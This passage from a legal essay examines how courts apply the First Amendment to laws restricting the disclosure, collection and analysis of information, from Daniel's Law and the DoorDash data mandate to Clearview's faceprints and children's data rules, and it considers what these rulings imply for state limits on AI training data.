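It is harder to call a company's speech commercial when the company publishes facts to the general public. In *Dahlstrom v. Sun-Times Media* (2015), the *Chicago Sun-Times* was investigating whether police had protected a nephew of Mayor Richard M. Daley after a man's death. Officers had stood beside the nephew in a lineup, and the newspaper wanted to show how closely they resembled him. It printed their names, along with birth months and years, heights, weights, and hair and eye colors taken from state driver records. The officers sued under the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act.

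The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the ban on obtaining the records did not restrict speech, because nobody has a constitutional right to the government's files. In *Sorrell*, Kennedy had similarly distinguished pharmacy records from police records. The court held that the ban on publishing the details did restrict speech, but called it content-neutral because it depended on where the newspaper had found them. Someone who learned an officer's height in another way could print it. The law passed intermediate scrutiny.

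The *Sun-Times* had a sympathetic case, since it was reporting on possible police misconduct. But according to the officers, it had acquired the records unlawfully itself, whereas the broadcaster in *Bartnicki* had played no part in the illegal recording. The judges also thought the physical details added little to the story, which seems a bit harsh given that the story was about physical resemblance. Their reasoning about how the newspaper got the records could help a state that restricts AI training data, provided its rule depends on how a developer got the data and not on what the data is about.

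The challenger won in *IMDb.com v. Becerra* (2020). California had tried to reduce age discrimination in Hollywood by requiring certain entertainment websites to remove a paying subscriber's age on request. In practice the law was aimed at IMDb, the film and television database. It restricted true facts on one subject and applied to one kind of website, the two features that had troubled Kennedy. IMDb hardly needed the statement that information is speech, because publishing an actor's age is plainly speech.

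The Ninth Circuit rejected California's argument that the profiles were commercial speech, because IMDb's public pages provide information without proposing a transaction. It applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down because California had not shown that it needed to restrict speech instead of enforcing its existing age discrimination laws more vigorously, and because the law left other publishers free to print the same ages.

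### New Jersey's Daniel's Law

Much like California's law, New Jersey's Daniel's Law requires a publisher to remove true information when a person asks. New Jersey passed it in response to a 2020 attack on Judge Esther Salas's family. A disgruntled lawyer found her home address online and went there to kill her. He killed her son, Daniel, and critically wounded her husband.

Daniel's Law, a New Jersey statute, protects current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, as well as immediate family members who live with them. The Third Circuit explained how it works in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025). A protected person sends a company written notice to stop disclosing a home address or unpublished phone number. If the company still discloses it more than ten business days later, the person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation,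 and for punitive damages if the company acted willfully or recklessly. "Disclosing" includes keeping the address available in a database, even if nobody searches for it.

Protected people may also assign their claims to others, which has turned enforcement into a business. Atlas Data Privacy finds companies that share its subscribers' details, sends the notices, sues, and splits any damages with the subscribers. A company that ignored one valid notice from each of Atlas's approximately 19,000 subscribers would owe at least $19 million.

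Atlas sued dozens of companies. We Inform LLC's *Joint Brief of Appellants* (2025) lists people-search services, the property site Zillow, Thomson Reuters and the Voter Reference Foundation among those sued. Some look like the data miners in *Sorrell*, while others publish information that voters or home buyers might want.

#### The November 2024 ruling

The companies asked Judge Harvey Bartle to dismiss the suits, arguing that the law was unconstitutional on its face. He refused in an order dated November 26, 2024, which FindLaw reproduces. He did not apply strict scrutiny. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses and Phone Numbers of Certain Officials* (2025), he used two older privacy cases, *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979) and *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989).

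In *Daily Mail*, newspapers printed the name of a boy charged with murder, and in *Florida Star*, a newspaper printed the name of a rape victim. The U.S. Supreme Court held in both cases that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance, unless it needs to do so to serve an interest of the highest order. The newspapers won both cases, but under this rule a state can still defend a privacy law by arguing that the fact has no public significance or that the state's interest is strong enough.

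Bartle found that protecting officials was an interest of the highest order, according to the law firm Klein Moynihan (2024). The companies also objected that they would owe damages even if they were not at fault. Bartle replied that New Jersey's highest court probably would not interpret the law that way, and he read it to require at least negligence. His ruling depended on this prediction about state law, because the Supreme Court in *Florida Star* had counted the lack of any fault requirement against the state. Without such a requirement, the law would have been much less likely to pass the test he chose.

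#### The briefs on appeal

The companies appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. According to *Atlas Data Privacy Corp., et al. v. We Inform LLC, et al*, a case page by EPIC, which opposes the companies, they relied on *Sorrell* to argue that their listings are protected speech. They conceded that New Jersey had compelling reasons for the law, but argued that it was content-based because it applies only to certain facts about certain people. They also argued that it was too broad to pass strict scrutiny because it punished companies even when they were not at fault, and that frightened companies would take down information the law doesn't cover.

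In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, the free speech group FIRE stressed another problem: an official can demand removal of an address that remains publicly available elsewhere, including in public records. This weakens the safety argument somewhat but doesn't defeat it. A determined attacker may search county property records, but the law may still stop someone who would only try a search engine.

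In a 2025 brief in *Atlas Data Privacy v. We Inform*, the New Jersey Attorney General argued for an easier test because laws protecting privacy at home have long coexisted with the First Amendment, most uses of Daniel's Law affect only commercial speech, and the law is content-neutral. The Attorney General also argued that the companies had to meet a demanding standard because they had challenged the law on its face.

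The last of the three arguments for an easier test looks weakest, because the law covers only the home addresses and phone numbers of certain officials, so whether it applies depends on what a publisher discloses. The commercial speech argument fits a company that sells contact lists better than it fits a website of voter records. But the state was defending against a facial challenge, so it didn't need every use of the law to be valid. The state did not go as far as EPIC, because it didn't deny in any of the three arguments that the listings are speech.

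#### The question for New Jersey's highest court

The Third Circuit heard the case in July 2025 but did not decide it. In September, it asked the New Jersey Supreme Court whether the law requires a mental state, such as negligence, and if so which one. Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote for the court that the law raised hard questions "because it restricts their speech". His order accepted that the First Amendment applies, but did not cite *Sorrell*.

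Bibas thought the answer might decide both of the companies' arguments. A law that punishes people without fault may be too broad to pass even intermediate scrutiny. It may also chill other speech, because a company with ten business days to process a notice may remove too much to be safe. He suggested a possible reply, that the law's coverage is clear and objective, so it might be the rare speech restriction that deters hardly anyone from lawful speech. He also left open the possibility of applying a test easier than strict scrutiny, which courts sometimes do when there is no realistic danger that officials are suppressing ideas.

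State law offered support both for and against reading a negligence requirement into the statute. The legislature had included one in an earlier version and then removed it, which suggests that it did not want one. But New Jersey courts prefer interpretations that keep a statute constitutional, and they have sometimes added words to do so.

At argument in March 2026, the justices asked whether the notice requirement itself ensured that only negligent companies would be liable, according to Law360's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp, et al v. We Inform, LLC, et al*. On August 12 they ruled that the law "contains no mental state requirement" for claims seeking actual damages, as the law firm Clark Hill reported in *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026). Their decision removed the assumption behind part of Bartle's ruling.

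First Amendment experts said the justices had probably doomed the law, according to Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*. They may be right, but the state still has a reasonable argument. A company becomes liable only after it has received a written request to remove specific details and had ten business days to act, which is quite different from punishing a publisher who didn't know that an address belonged to a judge.

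The case is back at the Third Circuit, which had not ruled on the law's constitutionality by late October 2026. Meanwhile, the court refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reported. If the law survives, individual companies could still argue that it is unconstitutional as applied to them. A site that publishes voter records would have a better chance than one that sells phone lists.

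### West Virginia's version fails

More than a dozen states have similar laws. West Virginia's version barred anyone from disclosing an official's home address or unpublished phone number when a reasonable person would expect harassment or harm to follow. In 2024, a retired law enforcement officer and others sued several people-search companies under that law.

In August 2025 Judge Michael Urbanski held that the law was content-based and failed strict scrutiny. He objected that a company could owe damages without notice and without knowing it had done anything wrong (Troutman Pepper Locke, *West Virginia's Daniel's Law Held Facially Unconstitutional*, 2025; the firm represents some of the companies in the New Jersey case). On appeal the officer argued that the law regulated speech "integral" to criminal conduct and should not face strict scrutiny (Foretek, *Ex-Law Officer Urges 4th Circ.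 To Uphold W.Va. Privacy Law*, 2026). This exception usually covers speech such as a request to commit a crime, and it is hard to extend to a directory whose publisher has no connection with any attacker.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for West Virginia and neighboring states, affirmed on October 27, 2026. *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judges found the law restricted speech based on its subject and made data brokers liable in too many circumstances. They also thought the law differed notably from other states' laws, partly because officials did not have to alert a company before suing.

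New Jersey can point to that difference, since its law does require notice. But West Virginia's law was narrower in one respect, because it applied only when a reasonable person would foresee danger, and New Jersey dropped a similar limit. The decision doesn't bind the Third Circuit, but it gives the companies a recent appellate ruling in their favor.

### New York's delivery app law

A 2021 New York City law required food delivery apps to disclose personal data, rather than restricting its disclosure. When someone orders through DoorDash, Grubhub or Uber Eats, the restaurant usually learns only the customer's first name, last initial and order. Under the law, the apps had to give a restaurant, on request, every customer's full name, phone number, email address, delivery address and order. City council members wanted restaurants to be able to market to their own customers, because the apps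 were using the data to advertise competing restaurants.

Judge Torres, who had upheld Michigan's limit on subscriber lists, struck this law down. The city argued that the law regulated conduct, but she wrote that "regulation of speech is the object" of the law (quoted in SDNY Blog). The city did not contest that point on appeal.

The Second Circuit affirmed in August 2026, in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York*. The opinion rests on compelled-speech doctrine. The judges reasoned that the law was content-based because it made the apps convey something they would otherwise keep to themselves. They cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* only once, for the point that a court needn't choose between two tests if the law fails both. (They also relied on a different *Sorrell*, about labels on lamps containing mercury. Both cases are named after William Sorrell, Vermont's attorney general at the time.) They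 called customer data "the very speech being compelled", but they did not have to explain why a list of addresses is speech, because the city had conceded that the First Amendment applied.

#### Why the lenient test did not apply

The city argued for Zauderer review, but the Second Circuit held that this test covers only disclosures about a company's own goods or services. Calorie counts describe the restaurant's food and a mercury label describes the manufacturer's lamp, but a customer's phone number describes the customer. The city replied that the apps sell access to customers, so the data described the service. The court answered that a disclosure about access might include the size of the customer base or the expected number of orders, but not every customer's name.

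This part of the opinion is more useful for AI law than the citation to *Sorrell*. A state that requires a developer to describe its own model can argue that the disclosure is about the developer's product. The state would have more trouble defending a demand for information about the model's users.

#### Why the law failed

The court assumed, in the city's favor, that the data was commercial speech and that the city's goals were substantial. The law still failed the last part of the Central Hudson test because it required much more disclosure than the city had justified. It presumed that every customer consented, and a customer who refused for one order had to refuse again for the next.

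The city could have asked customers to opt in, as Uber Eats already did under some of its agreements, or let one refusal stand until the customer withdrew it. The city objected that either change would give restaurants less data. The judges replied that any milder alternative would do the same when the data is the speech that the law compels. The city had also said that a small group of loyal customers placed a disproportionate share of orders, which undercut its claim to need every customer's details. The city offered no evidence that making customers refuse repeatedly served any purpose.

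Judge Michael Park agreed but thought there was a more fundamental problem, which was that helping restaurants compete with delivery apps was economic favoritism and could never justify compelling speech. He contrasted this goal with preventing deception and protecting health or safety, which have long supported required disclosures. A state defending an AI safety law could cite that distinction.

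The ruling against New York protects only the apps' main ordering services, and the court did not decide whether a law with a lasting opt-out would be valid. The ruling is consistent with *Boelter*, which upheld Michigan's law, because that law generally left the customer in control of the data, while New York's took most of that control away.

### How often courts accept coverage and uphold the law

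| Case | Information | Does the First Amendment apply? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *King* (2012) | Old arrests in background reports | Yes | Central Hudson | Upheld |
| *Dahlstrom* (2015) | Police officers' details from driver records | Yes for publishing, no for obtaining | Intermediate scrutiny | Upheld |
| *Boelter* (2016) | Magazine subscriber lists | Yes | Central Hudson | Upheld |
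| *ACA Connects* (2020) | Internet customers' data | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | Survived an early challenge; suit dropped |
| *IMDb* (2020) | Actors' ages | Yes | Strict scrutiny | Struck down |
| *Atlas* (2024) | New Jersey officials' addresses and phone numbers | Yes | *Daily Mail* and *Florida Star* | Survived a motion to dismiss; appeal pending |
| West Virginia's Daniel's Law (2025, affirmed 2026) | Officials' addresses and phone numbers | Yes | Strict scrutiny in the trial court | Struck down |
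| *DoorDash* (2026) | Delivery customers' contact details and orders | Yes, conceded on appeal | Central Hudson | Struck down |

In all eight cases, courts accepted or assumed that the First Amendment covered the disclosure, and the law survived in five. Two of those five wins are tentative, because Maine's law never faced a full trial and New Jersey's may soon be struck down. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the exact proportion doesn't mean much. But they do show that a government can successfully defend such a law even when a court finds that the First Amendment covers the disclosure.

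The audience seems to matter a great deal. When a company sold or used data privately, judges treated the speech as commercial, or assumed that it was, and three of the four laws survived. New York's law, which forced disclosure and had little evidence to support it, did not. Both laws that faced strict scrutiny restricted facts available to the general public, and both failed. *Dahlstrom* doesn't fit this pattern, because the newspaper published to everyone but still lost because of the source of the records.

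We can learn much more from these cases about disseminating information than about creating it. Only Maine's law directly limited what a company could do with data it already held and did not share, so it is the closest of the eight to a limit on training an AI model. It survived the one ruling on it, but that case involved data used largely for advertising, and an AI developer would argue that it uses data to make something more expressive than an ad.

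## Laws that restrict collecting, recording or analysing information

Most of the companies in the data-sale cases were communicating information to someone else. Laws can also restrict earlier steps, such as gathering facts, recording events or working out something new from existing material. Anyone who challenges such a law must rely on the word "creation" in Sorrell's statement that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and Kennedy offered little support for that word. Federal appeals courts have since developed its meaning, mostly in cases about cameras, microphones and notebooks.

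### Protecting the steps before speech

The U.S. Supreme Court had protected some early steps in producing speech before *Sorrell*. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell only on large publications. Kennedy's ink comparison comes from that case. In 1991 it struck down New York's "Son of Sam" law, which set aside the money that criminals earned by describing their crimes and made it available to victims and creditors. The law discouraged people from writing such books as well as from publishing them. Four days after *Sorrell*, in the California video game case, the Court said in a footnote that it "makes no difference" whether a regulation applies to creating, distributing or consuming speech. That footnote is arguably better authority than *Sorrell* for protecting the creation of speech, but it was about works that are obviously speech, such as books and games.

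The Seventh Circuit then applied the same reasoning to recordings in *ACLU of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned an Illinois eavesdropping law that would have covered the ACLU's plan to record police officers at work. The court reasoned that a right to publish a recording would be "largely ineffective" if the government could freely ban making one. In a 2015 case about tattoo parlors in Key West, the Eleventh Circuit similarly reasoned that, unless creating speech is also protected, officials who may not block speech could instead prevent its creation.

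This reasoning needs a limit, because almost any action can be a step toward speech. *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) supplies one. An American who wanted to see conditions in Cuba for himself argued that a travel ban violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, observing that nearly any restriction on action could be described as a decrease in "data flow". For example, unauthorized visitors to the White House might learn something useful about the government, but the First Amendment gives them no right to enter.

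Campbell (2016), in *Speech-Facilitating Conduct*, notes that free speech doctrine generally protects only expression, yet the Supreme Court has also recognized that government can abridge speech at different points in the process of producing it. These two lines of cases have always been hard to reconcile. The same tension arises in disputes over photography, campaign contributions and reporters' privileges, which scholars have mostly studied separately.

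### Photographs and water samples in Wyoming

Wyoming already punished trespassing when it passed two laws in 2015 on collecting "resource data", meaning information about land, water, plants or animals. The first version applied to data that someone meant to submit to a government agency, and it required agencies to expunge data collected in violation of the law. After a judge let a constitutional challenge proceed, the legislature amended the laws to drop the condition that someone meant to submit the data. The 2016 version punished anyone who crossed private land without permission and then collected data on neighboring land, including public land. "Collecting" meant taking a sample or preserving information in any form, as long as the person also recorded the location.

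The penalties were higher than for ordinary trespass, where someone who knowingly trespassed faced up to six months in jail and a $750 fine. A person who crossed a private field and then photographed an elk on public land, noting the coordinates, faced up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, even without knowing that the field was private. Wyoming's separate law about trespassing to hunt, fish or collect antlers also had a maximum jail term of six months.

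In *Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wyoming and several nearby states, held that collecting environmental data was "the protected creation of speech". It quoted *Sorrell*'s statement that information is speech as settled law, without asking whether Justice Kennedy had needed it to decide *Sorrell*. The challengers included an environmental group that reported water quality readings to the state and another that had sent location-tagged photographs to federal wildlife officials. The judges thought that a person taking notes on a habitat was creating speech, just as a person filming the police was.

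Water samples were a harder case because a jar of river water expresses nothing. The Tenth Circuit relied on the requirement that the collector also record the location, information the groups needed for their advocacy. It is slightly odd that the First Amendment covered the sampling because of a detail Wyoming had written into its own definition.

Wyoming replied that nobody has a right to trespass, and cited *Zemel*. The judges agreed that *Zemel* might have defeated a challenge to the general trespass law. But they said Wyoming had increased the punishment for trespassers who gathered information, which was more like banning travel to Cuba for the purpose of writing about it. They decided only that the First Amendment applied, and left the level of scrutiny to the trial judge, who struck the provisions down in 2018.

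The difference between the two trespass laws probably matters more than the quotation from *Sorrell*. Taking the same photograph of an elk could lose its protection if the state enforced an ordinary trespass law against the photographer.

### Undercover recording in North Carolina and Oregon

North Carolina's Property Protection Act let employers sue people who entered nonpublic areas and exceeded their authority to be there. PETA, an animal rights group that wanted its investigators to work undercover in animal laboratories, challenged four provisions. Two applied to employees who took the job for a purpose other than employment, copied documents or made recordings, and used them to breach a duty of loyalty to the employer. The third covered unattended cameras, and the fourth covered any act that substantially interfered with the ownership or possession of property. Employers could collect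 $5,000 a day on top of their actual losses.

In *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. North Carolina Farm Bureau* (2023), the Fourth Circuit ruled two to one for PETA. Judge Henry Floyd wrote that the "creation" of information deserves as much protection as its "dissemination", citing *Sorrell* for both words. Under the two loyalty provisions, an investigator who copied documents but did not disclose them was not liable, and one who published a flattering article was unlikely to breach a duty of loyalty. The act therefore punished criticism in practice, and Floyd applied strict scrutiny, which the state had conceded the act could not pass.

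He found that the provisions also failed intermediate scrutiny. North Carolina had no evidence that it had seriously tried existing laws or milder ones first, and the provisions fitted their purposes badly. The loyalty provisions did not apply to genuine employees, even though a genuine employee who secretly taped a private conversation would invade privacy just as much as an undercover one.

Judge Allison Rushing dissented, relying on the court's earlier decision about ABC reporters who took jobs at Food Lion grocery stores and secretly filmed how the stores handled meat. The court had let Food Lion sue the reporters for trespass and disloyalty without applying First Amendment scrutiny to those claims. The facts of the two cases are very similar, and Rushing had a good argument that the precedent controlled. Floyd's best answer was that North Carolina's highest court had since rejected the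 broad duty of loyalty on which the Food Lion decision depended, so the legislature had written a new rule and could not claim to be enforcing an existing one that happened to affect reporters.

The trial judge had declared that all recording is protected speech and had struck down two provisions entirely. The Fourth Circuit majority reversed that part of the ruling, asking whether placing a hidden camera in a chief executive's home or photographing documents to steal trade secrets would be protected speech. It protected only recording in an employer's nonpublic areas "as part of newsgathering". The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in October 2023, according to the ABA Journal.

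Since 1959, Oregon has generally required anyone who records a face-to-face conversation to tell all the participants. Project Veritas, a conservative group known for undercover recordings, wanted to record officials, police officers and protesters in secret. In *Project Veritas v. Michael Schmidt* (2025), an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment covered this secret recording, because the group was making newsworthy recordings that it had a right to publish. Judge Morgan Christen cited *Sorrell* as one of several authorities for protecting the creation of speech.

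Oregon still won. Its law has exceptions, including one for openly recording police officers on duty. Project Veritas argued that the exceptions made the law content-based because an official would have to listen to a recording to tell whether it was legal. Christen replied that a rule can require some attention to content and still be neutral, as long as it doesn't discriminate by viewpoint or topic. She applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the state had a significant interest in people knowing when someone was recording them. The law required only notice, not consent, and reporters could still go undercover and take notes or film without sound.

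Two dissenting judges thought the law was far too broad because it protects even conversations in which nobody could expect privacy. They would also have applied strict scrutiny because of the police exception. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Decline to Hear Project Veritas Challenge of Oregon Law*, 2025).

The judges rejected both North Carolina's and Oregon's arguments that recording was mere conduct. The laws differed mainly in that liability in North Carolina often depended on what the investigator later did with the information, while Oregon's rule applied whether a recording would embarrass its subject or flatter them.

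Christen also tried to say where protection for early steps ends. A law about logging may raise the price of paper, and a law about mining silica sand may raise the price of the microprocessors used to write an article. She said it was "certainly not obvious" that the First Amendment would always apply to such activities, where any burden on speech is incidental. But because Oregon's law regulated the recording itself, she did not draw a line between those examples and a tape recorder.

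### Clearview's faceprints

A recording resembles what its maker later publishes, but in the Clearview AI litigation, Illinois courts considered a company that copied material other people had published and computed something new from it.

Clearview collected more than three billion photographs of faces from the internet, according to the plaintiffs. Its software measured each face and turned the measurements into a "faceprint", a set of numbers that can distinguish one person from another. A customer, typically a police department, could upload a picture of a stranger and receive matching photographs with links to the websites where they had appeared.

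Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. The act does not treat photographs as biometric identifiers. Clearview AI, which had not asked anyone for permission, argued that capturing faceprints from public images and analyzing them was protected speech, according to *Valentine's Day Order Gives No Love to Clearview AI's First Amendment Arguments* (2022), on the law firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

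Clearview's opponents disagreed about whether the First Amendment covers faceprinting. The ACLU (2021), which had brought the state case, argued in a brief in the federal case that the act regulates conduct, not speech, and would pass intermediate scrutiny anyway. EFF, a digital rights group that had also filed a brief against Clearview, thought the First Amendment did protect faceprinting. It favored intermediate scrutiny because the faceprints did not concern a public matter and Clearview's purposes were solely commercial. EFF also defends the right to film the police, so it had a reason not to call collecting information mere conduct.

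#### The 2021 state ruling

Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson of the Cook County Circuit Court took a position close to EFF's. She accepted that Clearview's work involved "expression and its predicates", which gave it some First Amendment protection. Her reasoning resembles that in the recording cases, because making a faceprint is a step toward telling a customer who somebody is.

She then found the act content-neutral. According to the Federalist Society's *ACLU v. Clearview AI*, she used a distinction that law professors had drawn in a brief between a rule about the source of information and a rule about its content. The Seventh Circuit had reasoned similarly in *Dahlstrom* when it upheld a limit on publishing police officers' details taken from driver records.

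The consent rule survived intermediate scrutiny. Meyerson thought it burdened Clearview no more than necessary because it "returns control over citizens' biometrics" to the people at risk, as EFF quoted her. She also said that people whose biometric data has been compromised are hard to compensate. Unlike a stolen password, a face can't be changed. Clearview complained that it could not run its business if it had to get consent. She answered that this resulted from having "blindly created billions of faceprints" without considering whether every state allowed it.

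#### The 2022 federal ruling

Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman reached the same result in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, which combined lawsuits from Illinois and New York. *Biometric privacy statute does not violate First Amendment*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, explains that she treated Clearview's activity as a mixture of speech and nonspeech. She therefore used the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, a law that regulates the nonspeech part must be within the government's power, serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

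Coleman found that Illinois was protecting highly sensitive information from unauthorized collection, and that the act and its exceptions didn't favor a viewpoint or restrict discussion of a whole topic. According to internetcases, she found the act narrow enough because residents could still consent to sharing their data, and she found that it did not prohibit a substantial amount of protected speech. She also rejected Clearview's argument that the act's exception for photographs covered its faceprints, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (*Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*).

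Both judges ruled on motions to dismiss, so they assumed the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and decided only that the cases could continue. Neither ruling binds other courts. The ACLU's case settled in May 2022, and Coleman approved a settlement in the federal case in 2025.

#### Public photographs and nonpublic measurements

An essay on FIRE's website argues that Clearview took its faceprints from pictures anyone can find online, so nobody could reasonably expect privacy in them. Coleman answered this argument by distinguishing the posted photographs from the nonpublic biometric data that Clearview extracted from them. Posting a picture lets strangers see a person's face, but it doesn't give them a way to find all of that person's other pictures.

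This account of the harm is sensible, but it is a weaker argument about coverage. Any new finding is nonpublic until somebody works it out. A researcher who compares thousands of public court records and finds that one judge gives unusually long sentences has also extracted something no single record revealed. If analysis lost protection whenever it produced a nonpublic fact, the word "creation" would mean very little. Under Bambauer's test, the Illinois act would probably trigger coverage, because it stops a company from learning who is in a picture. She and the law professor Eugene Volokh joined a brief in the state case, which appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview AI lawsuit*. The rulings are more persuasive if they rest on the strength of the state's reasons, as both judges' use of intermediate scrutiny suggests.

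Clearview is the closest factual match so far to building an AI model from scraped data. In each, a company copies an enormous amount of public material without permission, runs a program over it, and keeps numbers that no person will read. A state defending a limit on scraping would want to cite both rulings, but a developer could reply that even Clearview got some First Amendment protection.

Each faceprint, however, belongs to one person and exists to identify that person, which is why requiring that person's consent made sense. Training adjusts a language model's parameters using the whole collection of documents, and usually no single parameter corresponds to a particular author or document. Models can memorize and repeat personal details, but identifying people is not normally their purpose. A state would therefore need a different interest to justify most limits on training, and an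 individual consent rule would be much harder to apply. Clearview's customers received a list of matching photographs, whereas people use a chatbot to get explanations, stories and arguments, which look far more like the speech that the First Amendment traditionally protects.

### Children's data in California

A California trial judge read *Sorrell* much more broadly in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. It challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. With some exceptions, the act barred businesses from collecting, selling, sharing or keeping a child's personal information that they did not need to provide the service. It also restricted using the information for new purposes and profiling children by default. (A separate part required businesses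 to write reports on risks to children.)

California argued that the act's data rules regulated conduct rather than speech. In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman disagreed and blocked the act. She reasoned from *Sorrell* that a law regulates protected expression if it limits the availability and use of information by some speakers but not others, and for some purposes but not others. The act applied only to for-profit businesses, so nonprofits and government agencies could still collect the same information about children.

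Freeman assumed in California's favor that the lenient commercial speech standard applied, but still thought the state would probably lose. She was not convinced that the data limits would prevent the harms that concerned the legislature, and she worried that a limit on profiling could keep useful material from vulnerable teenagers.

Freeman's approach goes further than Kennedy's. Unlike Vermont's exceptions, California's exemption for nonprofits didn't obviously help one side of a debate, and many consumer protection laws apply only to businesses. If exempting nonprofits is enough to turn a data rule into a speech rule, then most privacy statutes regulate speech, which is roughly what Breyer feared. Her approach fits Kennedy's language better than it fits the facts of Sorrell, since he did write about restraints on how people may use information.

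In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept Freeman's injunction against the risk reports but vacated the rest. The Supreme Court had just held, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), that anyone challenging a law on its face must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Freeman had not made that comparison for the data rules. For example, a limit on keeping a child's precise location might burden very little speech, even if a limit on choosing which articles to recommend burdens a great deal. The appeals court neither adopted nor rejected her reading of *Sorrell*.

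In March 2025 she blocked the whole act again, mainly for a different reason. The act covers a business only if children are likely to visit its service, and she thought that depended on the service's content. She therefore considered the act content-based and subject to strict scrutiny. California appealed this order too. Companies can still quote the 2023 opinion's reasoning, but the opinion is a trial judge's prediction at a preliminary stage, and a higher court has set aside the part of the injunction that depended on it.

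### Gathering facts without a plan to communicate them

The groups that won protection for collecting or recording information all planned to share what they found. PETA wanted to publicize cruelty to animals, Project Veritas wanted to publish its recordings, and the Wyoming groups wanted to influence environmental policy. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment would have protected their work without such a plan.

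The opinions can be read either way on whether collecting information is protected when the collector doesn't intend to publish it. The Tenth Circuit first held that collecting resource data was protected creation of speech, and only then added that the challengers used the data to further public debate. Wyoming's amended law no longer required an intent to submit the data, so the court could have treated a private notebook as covered. But the reasoning it borrowed from the recording cases protects gathering information because people have a right to publish the results. That reason is much weaker for someone who will never publish anything.

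The Ninth Circuit acknowledged the problem but did not resolve it. Stanley Kubrick was plainly engaged in expression when he filmed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but Christen thought it "far from obvious" that the same was true of a store owner who runs a security camera and regularly deletes the footage. She cited Bhagwat, who argues that speech requires an audience, and Seth Kreimer, another law professor, who argues that protection does not require an outside audience.

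Judge Mark Bennett, who agreed only with the result, thought that secret recording should not automatically count as speech. He considered pressing a record button "purely mechanical" and thought that, unlike tattooing or painting, it conveys no message. His position has the advantage of keeping *Zemel*'s limit meaningful. If creating information counted as speech without some connection to communication, every rule about devices such as cash registers and electricity meters, which create information all day, could become a free speech dispute.

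But people often don't know whether they have anything to say until they have gathered the facts. A biologist may sample a river for years before finding something worth reporting, and an employee may start keeping notes before deciding whether to become a whistleblower. A rule that protected only those who planned to publish would let officials intervene when the public knows least. It would also seem to leave private diaries unprotected. Bambauer's theory avoids this difficulty because it protects learning itself.

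A court that required a plan to communicate would still have to decide what the collector must plan to communicate. The Wyoming groups intended to pass on the photographs and readings they had collected. Clearview intended to show people only the matches it found using faceprints, not the faceprints themselves. An AI developer expects people to read its model's output, but usually not the training data or the parameters.

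## When a burden on information counts as incidental to regulating conduct

If creating and sharing information are both speech, many ordinary business rules start to look like speech laws, such as those governing how lenders use credit records or how insurers use claims histories to set premiums. Breyer raised this problem in his *Sorrell* dissent, and Kennedy answered in part that laws regulating commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. Lower courts have since had to decide what "incidental" means for businesses that routinely handle information. They usually start by asking what a person must do to break the law.

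### Asking about pay and relying on it

Employers often base a new employee's salary on their previous one. Philadelphia passed an ordinance in 2017 because it thought this practice carried past discrimination against women and minorities from one job to the next. The ordinance barred employers from asking applicants about their past pay. It also barred them from relying on it to set a salary, unless the applicant had knowingly and willingly disclosed it. Repeat violators faced up to 90 days in jail, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

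In *Greater Philadelphia Chamber of Commerce v. City of Philadelphia*, the Chamber challenged an ordinance that barred employers from asking about job applicants' wage history and from relying on it to set pay. The trial judge concluded that the ban on asking regulated speech but the ban on relying did not. The Third Circuit agreed on both points in 2020.

The Chamber argued that a salary offer tells an applicant what the employer thinks the work is worth. The judges replied that employers could still discuss an applicant's value and offer any salary that wasn't based on the applicant's salary history. The Chamber also pointed out that the ordinance mentioned negotiating and drafting contracts, which people do with words. But those were only examples of stages at which the ban applied, and an employer broke it by relying on salary history. The judges added that illegal conduct doesn't become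 protected speech merely because someone used language to carry it out.

The court contrasted the reliance ban with a Florida law that barred doctors from asking patients about gun ownership, or noting it in their records, unless it was relevant to care. Another appeals court had treated those provisions as limits on speech. The law also barred doctors from discriminating against gun owners, and that provision did not raise a speech issue.

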